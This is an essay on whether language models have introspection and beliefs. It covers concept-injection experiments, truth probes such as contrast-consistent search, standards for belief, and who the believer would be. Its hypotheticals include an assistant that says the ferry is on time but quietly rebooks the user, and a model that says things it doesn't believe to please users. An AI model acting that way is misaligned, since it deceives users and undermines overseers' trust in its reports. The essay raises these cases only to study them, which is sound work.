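People also combine access with inference when they explain their own choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers comparing four identical pairs of stockings chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked. In related experiments, people who had only heard about a situation gave much the same explanations as those who had been in it, which suggests that both groups were relying on common sense.

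The shoppers still knew which pair they preferred. The last pair they examined may also have seemed better made to them, in which case they reported that impression correctly and were mistaken only about its cause.

Experiments on *choice blindness* show that people can be wrong about what they chose. In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used sleight of hand to give a participant the photograph she had rejected, then asked why she had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice by mentioning details that appeared only in the rejected photograph, such as earrings. Comșa and Shanahan cite research of this kind when describing theories that people understand their own minds in much the same way as they understand other people's.

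Lindsey ran a similar experiment on Claude. After forcing it to answer "bread" where the word made no sense, he asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident. But if he had injected a vector for "bread" into its activations before the forced word, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector afterwards didn't have this effect. Its answer about whether it had meant to say "bread" therefore seems to have depended on its earlier activations.

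### What an accuracy score assumes

A researcher can mark "bread" as the right answer only if she already has reason to think the injected state is about bread. If the report determined the state's content, answering "apple" would make the state about apples, and the model could never be wrong. Anyone who scores a report for accuracy therefore assumes that something other than that report determines the content.

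This assumption is weaker than the constitution claim. A philosopher who thinks that past correct reports helped give a type of state its content could still judge today's report wrong. The experiments cannot prove the assumption, because every score depends on it. Some views of the human mind cast doubt on it. Geiping, citing Boyle and Moran, describes one on which monitoring partly constitutes human mental states.

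Some tests avoid the problem because they don't depend on content. Geiping trains models to report which of their "experts", alternative blocks within a layer, processed a particular word. A log of the computation records the correct answer. But "layer 17 used expert 40" describes the vehicle rather than its content, so a model could learn to report this perfectly without being able to say what any of its states are about. Tests of whether a model can detect an injected vector are similar, because the researcher knows whether she added one regardless of what it represents.

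Naming the concept requires a label, which the experimenters supply. Lindsey labels each vector with the word in the prompt used to produce it, but admits that the vectors "may carry other meanings" for the model. For example, the "bread" activation is recorded just before a reply about bread, so it might represent a plan to talk about bread.

One could support the label by showing that the vector makes the model write about bread. This evidence doesn't rely on self-reports, but it is then less impressive that the model names the concept, because the same effect makes "bread" a likely answer.

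When a model names the wrong concept for an injected vector, the error seems to come from the model's guessing habits rather than from a wrong label on the vector. Lederman and Mahowald found that wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and one version of Claude Opus 4 often answered "apple" even when Lindsey had injected nothing. If the "bread" vector always led to "apple", and other vectors led to other answers, the researchers might have mislabelled it. A random vector has no label, so when a model says that one is about "mirror", nobody can mark the answer right or wrong.

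Atkinson and colleagues use a better standard of accuracy because they compare the model's reports with weights inferred from its choices rather than with the weights they intended to teach it. A similar approach could improve concept injection. A researcher could first use a state's effect on an answer about legs to establish which animal the state represents, as in Gurnee and colleagues' spider experiment, and then ask the model in a separate run which animal it has in mind.

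## From content in a part to belief in the whole system

One can accept that a state in a model's middle layers represents a spider and still deny that the model believes or thinks anything about spiders. To establish a belief, a researcher would also have to find a complete proposition, show that the model takes it to be true, and say who or what the believer is. Concepts alone are not enough because, as Chalmers points out, a system in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans".

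### One proposition, four attitudes

Representing a complete proposition isn't enough for belief either. For example, there are at least four ways a travel assistant built on a language model could represent the proposition that the ferry is late.

| How the model represents "the ferry is late" | What might lead to this | What the assistant does next |
|---|---|---|
| As true | The harbour's website reports a delay | Moves the user to a later train |
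| As false | The website says the ferry is on time | Keeps the booking |
| As asked about | The user asks whether the ferry is late | Checks the website |
| As believed by someone else | Tom thinks there is a delay, but the website says there isn't | Keeps the booking and expects Tom to turn up late |

A probe that detected only the subject matter could give the same high score in all four cases, even though the assistant believes that the ferry is late only in the first. In the last case, the assistant has a belief about Tom.

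Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, suggest looking for an internal tag that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to determine its output. The model must use the tag, because if the tag were only a further content, such as "the sentence about the ferry is true", the model could accept, reject or merely consider that content too, and would need another tag to mark which. The tag amounts to belief only if later processing treats the marked sentence in the way the first row describes.

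### Contrast-consistent search

Azaria and Mitchell looked for such a tag by training probes on statements labeled true or false. Their statements included "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to 40–60%, even after the probes had trained on other negated sentences.

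In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed *contrast-consistent search*, which doesn't need to be told which statements are true. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes the basic set-up:

1. Turn each statement into a pair, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No."
2. Record the model's activation for each version at one layer. Remove the average difference between the "Yes" and "No" versions, so that a probe can't succeed just by reading the last word.
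3. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make the following loss as small as possible on average:

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second penalises a probe that gives both versions a probability of 0.5. For example, 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0 + 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0 + 0.25.

Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the loss, so the researcher needs some other way to tell which end of the scale means "true". *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that the method still requires datasets with clear positive and negative cases.

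According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026), Burns and colleagues could recover the truth from a model's activations even when the model gave a wrong answer. If what they found was the model's belief, this would be the stronger kind of separability, in which a whole system believes one thing and says another.

But many other properties satisfy the same constraints. Suppose each text in the dataset also mentions what Tom thinks. A probe for "Tom accepts this" would give a high probability to the version he agrees with and a low probability to the other, so its loss would be as low as a truth probe's. The method can't distinguish the first row of the table from the last. Herrmann and Levinstein give three more examples: being true in some other possible world, being believed by most Westerners, and being both true and easy to verify. The first always fits, because in any possible world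 exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The other two fit only where Westerners mostly agree or the facts are easy to check, but usable datasets consist largely of such statements.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, replaced the search with a problem that has an exact solution. Their version performed about as well as the original, and its results didn't depend on the probe's random starting point. However, the direction it finds could still represent Tom's opinion.

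### How truth probes generalise

Marks and Tegmark (2023) went back to labeled statements and used a very simple probe, the *mass-mean* probe. It takes the difference between two averages as the direction of truth:

d = average h(true statements) − average h(false statements)

They reported that such directions carry over from one dataset to another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a decoder trained only on the wording of the same statements. After training on statements about cities and the negations of those statements, the decoder had an accuracy of 0.50 on negated statements about Spanish–English translations, no better than chance. The published probes scored 0.96 on Llama-2-13B and 0.99 on Llama-2-70B, so they must have picked up much more than wording.

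They did much worse when trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one is smaller. The wording decoder got every statement wrong, presumably because it had learned which numbers go with a true "larger than" and applied the same rule to "smaller than". The probe on the smaller model was right only 7% of the time, so it may have learned something similar. The probe on the larger model was right 55% of the time, which is close to guessing.

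The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative facts worked almost perfectly on such facts from layer 4 onwards. But when tested on negated versions in layers 4 to 10, they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. One explanation is that these early layers register whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, so the probes rate both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled negation well. A researcher who tested only affirmative facts would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

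### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation is belief-like to the extent that it meets their standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe is a useful test case.

*Accuracy* means that the probe's readings are mostly true on questions where the model should know the answer. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that the speaker is right about simple matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and considers the speaker's views on monetary policy later. The probe trained on statements about cities and their negations is very accurate, at least on statements about translations. Nobody can check its accuracy on contested claims such as "humans have free will", although a model's beliefs about these are often the ones people most want to know.

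*Coherence* requires that the representation be logically consistent, assign the same truth value when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The results are mixed. The probe trained on both cities and negations works on new negations, but Herrmann and Levinstein note that Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions for affirmative and negated statements about cities. The problem with "larger" and "smaller" is also a failure of coherence, since anyone who believes that seven is larger than two should believe that two is smaller than seven.

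*Uniformity* means that the same representation, read in the same way, works for every subject. The generalization from cities to Spanish vocabulary is evidence of some uniformity. But Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers as sentences became more logically complex, so no single layer was best for all sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein say that a good theory of where to look could restore uniformity, and that they require uniformity partly for our convenience. They accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense. A lack of uniformity therefore seems to count more against our ability to find the model's beliefs than against its having them.

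*Use* requires the model to rely on the representation as one relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, shifted its activation from the "true" side to the "false" side or the reverse, and measured whether the probabilities of answering "True" and "False" changed. Even a complete reversal would show only that the direction affects how the model labels statements. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a better test, in which researchers shift the state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and then ask what to take out in the rain. If the model recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the state to give advice. They add that broad tests of use are hard to design because nobody knows enough about how models produce their outputs. A liar and an honest speaker can both benefit from the same true belief while saying different things.

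By these standards, what the probe found is more like a belief than a detector of subject matter, but this is uncertain because its coherence is uneven and its use was tested only narrowly. None of the four standards requires the model to report the belief or to have an attitude about it.

### Logging a system's attitudes

Chalmers proposes a more ambitious project, *propositional interpretability*, which would explain a system through all its attitudes to propositions, including goals and degrees of confidence. He challenges researchers to build a *thought logger*, a program that takes the facts about a network's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and lists the network's attitudes over time. While the network plays chess, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

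A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that the ferry is late arguably also believes that the ferry is late or the moon is made of cheese, and the same holds for any other proposition placed after the "or". Chalmers suggests three ways to shorten the log. The logger could include only *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the time and which Chalmers expects to find in the activations. It could include only the most significant attitudes, or search for those that meet some criterion.

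The first option leaves out most of what we ordinarily call belief. A sleeping woman believes that Paris is in France, and a model presumably has similar *dispositional* beliefs stored in its weights while discussing ferries. Some of these beliefs may have no separate vehicle. A model may never have encoded that Paris is closer to Lyon than to Tokyo, but it can work this out immediately when asked. One could say that it believed this all along because it was ready to judge it. One could also say that it formed the belief when asked, as Stich says of Hess's subjects and the enlarged pupils.

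Two systems can also hold the same belief for different reasons. One may believe "the ferry is late or cancelled" only because it believes the ferry is late, while the other has read that the ferry is either late or cancelled. If both then learn that the ferry isn't late, the first should drop the belief and the second should conclude that the ferry is cancelled. A bare list of attitudes would include the same entry for both systems. Chalmers would add *reason logging*, which records which attitudes support which others.

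Current tools are far from achieving this. A probe tests one proposition at a time, and training it requires knowing whether that proposition is true. Nobody has a list of a model's real goals, so a probe for goals can't be trained the same way. Sparse autoencoders find many concepts without labels, but no network could have a separate feature for every proposition. Chalmers finds more promise in work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe for names, another for countries, and a third to detect which name and country the model has bound together. With these probes they could read propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only ones of that form.

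In another of his examples, Meng and colleagues located a middle layer that was important when a model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it wrote "Rome". The altered model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Stich's test of inferential integration doesn't clearly settle whether this state is a belief, because the state combines with only some of the model's other information.

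### Belief as the best account of behaviour

Interpretationists such as Dennett would start from what the whole system does. On their view, as Goldstein and Levinstein present it, beliefs and desires are attributed together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed. Whether one direction in one layer encodes truth isn't directly relevant to what the system believes.

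A model's reports are then part of the evidence about what it believes. If the travel assistant says that the ferry is on time and leaves the user's booking unchanged, the natural conclusion is that it believes the ferry is on time, even if a truth probe indicates otherwise. If it says this but moves the user to a later train without telling them, it may be better to conclude that it believes the ferry is late and has misreported this. An interpretationist can therefore accept that a whole system has a belief it doesn't report, provided the belief affects something else the system does.

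Representationalists hold that a system believes a proposition only if it has an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right causal role. A state that a truth probe detects but that never affects behaviour would lack that role, so representationalists and interpretationists can agree that it isn't a belief. They disagree more about a system that consistently acts as if the ferry were late but has no single state representing this. Interpretationists can still say that the system believes the ferry is late.

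The interpretationist's main difficulty is that a small change in a prompt can lead to a very different answer. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or that one agent with a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may say things it doesn't believe. If the second possibility is correct, it is hard to learn a model's beliefs from its answers alone. A third possibility, which Chalmers takes from Schwitzgebel's work on people, is that on some questions the model is *in between* believing and not believing.

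Coding agents offer better evidence of belief than single answers do. They break a task into steps, test their work and revise plans that fail. It is easy to describe this behaviour in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to make it work. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these goals, that an agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and that its behaviour may reflect several competing influences from training and prompts. They leave open whether such an agent has real beliefs.

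### Who the believer would be

If each conversation involves a different agent, then the network isn't the believer. Chalmers defends a view of this sort. The abstract of his talk *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* describes what we talk to as a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs, a term that leaves open whether these are real beliefs. It identifies this agent with a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists the other candidates: the model itself, the hardware running it, and a virtual instance spread across several machines.

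A good reason to treat each conversation, rather than the network, as the believer is that one network can serve thousands of people at once. If one user tells it that the ferry is late and another tells it that the ferry is on time, a single believer would hold both beliefs, while two conversational agents would hold one each. But the network's information about Paris is stored in weights that all the conversations share, so it seems odd to say that thousands of agents each believe it separately. Perhaps the network has the lasting beliefs and each conversation adds temporary ones.

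A network can also play characters. Suppose a user asks it to play a man who thinks the earth is flat. It writes "I'm certain the earth is flat", while a truth probe marks the claim that the earth is flat as false. The report may be correct about the character's belief and the probe about the network's, in which case they don't conflict. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) says that Anthropic treats Claude itself as a character that controls the output of a network capable of producing others. So a difference between Claude's reports and the network's states might also involve two believers, Claude and the network, unless the state also functions as a belief for Claude.

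A model's use of "I" is weak evidence about who holds a belief, because training on 1,200 short dialogues can evidently change what the model treats as itself. Hao and Ho trained five open models on dialogues that identified "I" with the model's weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. They then asked the models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. Before this training, the models said yes less than 1% of the time. Afterwards, those trained to identify with their weights said yes in 70% of responses, and those trained to identify with their running process never did.

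There may also be no believer. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, treats our dealings with chatbots as make-believe. On that approach, a chatbot could believe that the ferry is late only in the sense that Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer. The network's states could still have content, just as there are real facts about the ink in a copy of *Hamlet*, but they would not belong to a believer.

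### Whether belief needs a second-order attitude

Belief more plausibly requires a second-order attitude than content does. Davidson thought that a believer must understand that she could be wrong, and Aristotle thought that belief involves having been persuaded. Stich counts awareness of what one believes as a normal mark of belief. These views give some reason to expect a believer to have some grasp of what it believes, but no reason to expect the same of the part of the visual system that measures depth.

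Goldstein and Levinstein discuss Grace Helton's argument that a system has a belief only if it can revise that belief in response to strong evidence. A system can do this without noticing that it was wrong. When the assistant reads that the ferry is back on schedule, it only has to start representing the ferry as on time and act accordingly. It needn't represent its earlier belief. Goldstein and Levinstein note that models can change their views in this way during a conversation even though their weights stay fixed.

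Infants and dogs seem to have beliefs without thinking about those beliefs, which is another reason to doubt the requirement. Interpretationists also have no general reason to impose it. They would attribute a belief about a belief only where it was needed to explain behaviour, for instance if the assistant said it might be wrong about the ferry and checked again before changing the booking.

Like Davidson's argument, the other arguments in favour support only a general ability to think about one's beliefs, not a separate attitude to each one. A person who understands that her beliefs can be false may never lend her brother money because she believes he is unreliable, yet not realise that she believes this. If a language model had the same general understanding, it too could have a belief without realising it.
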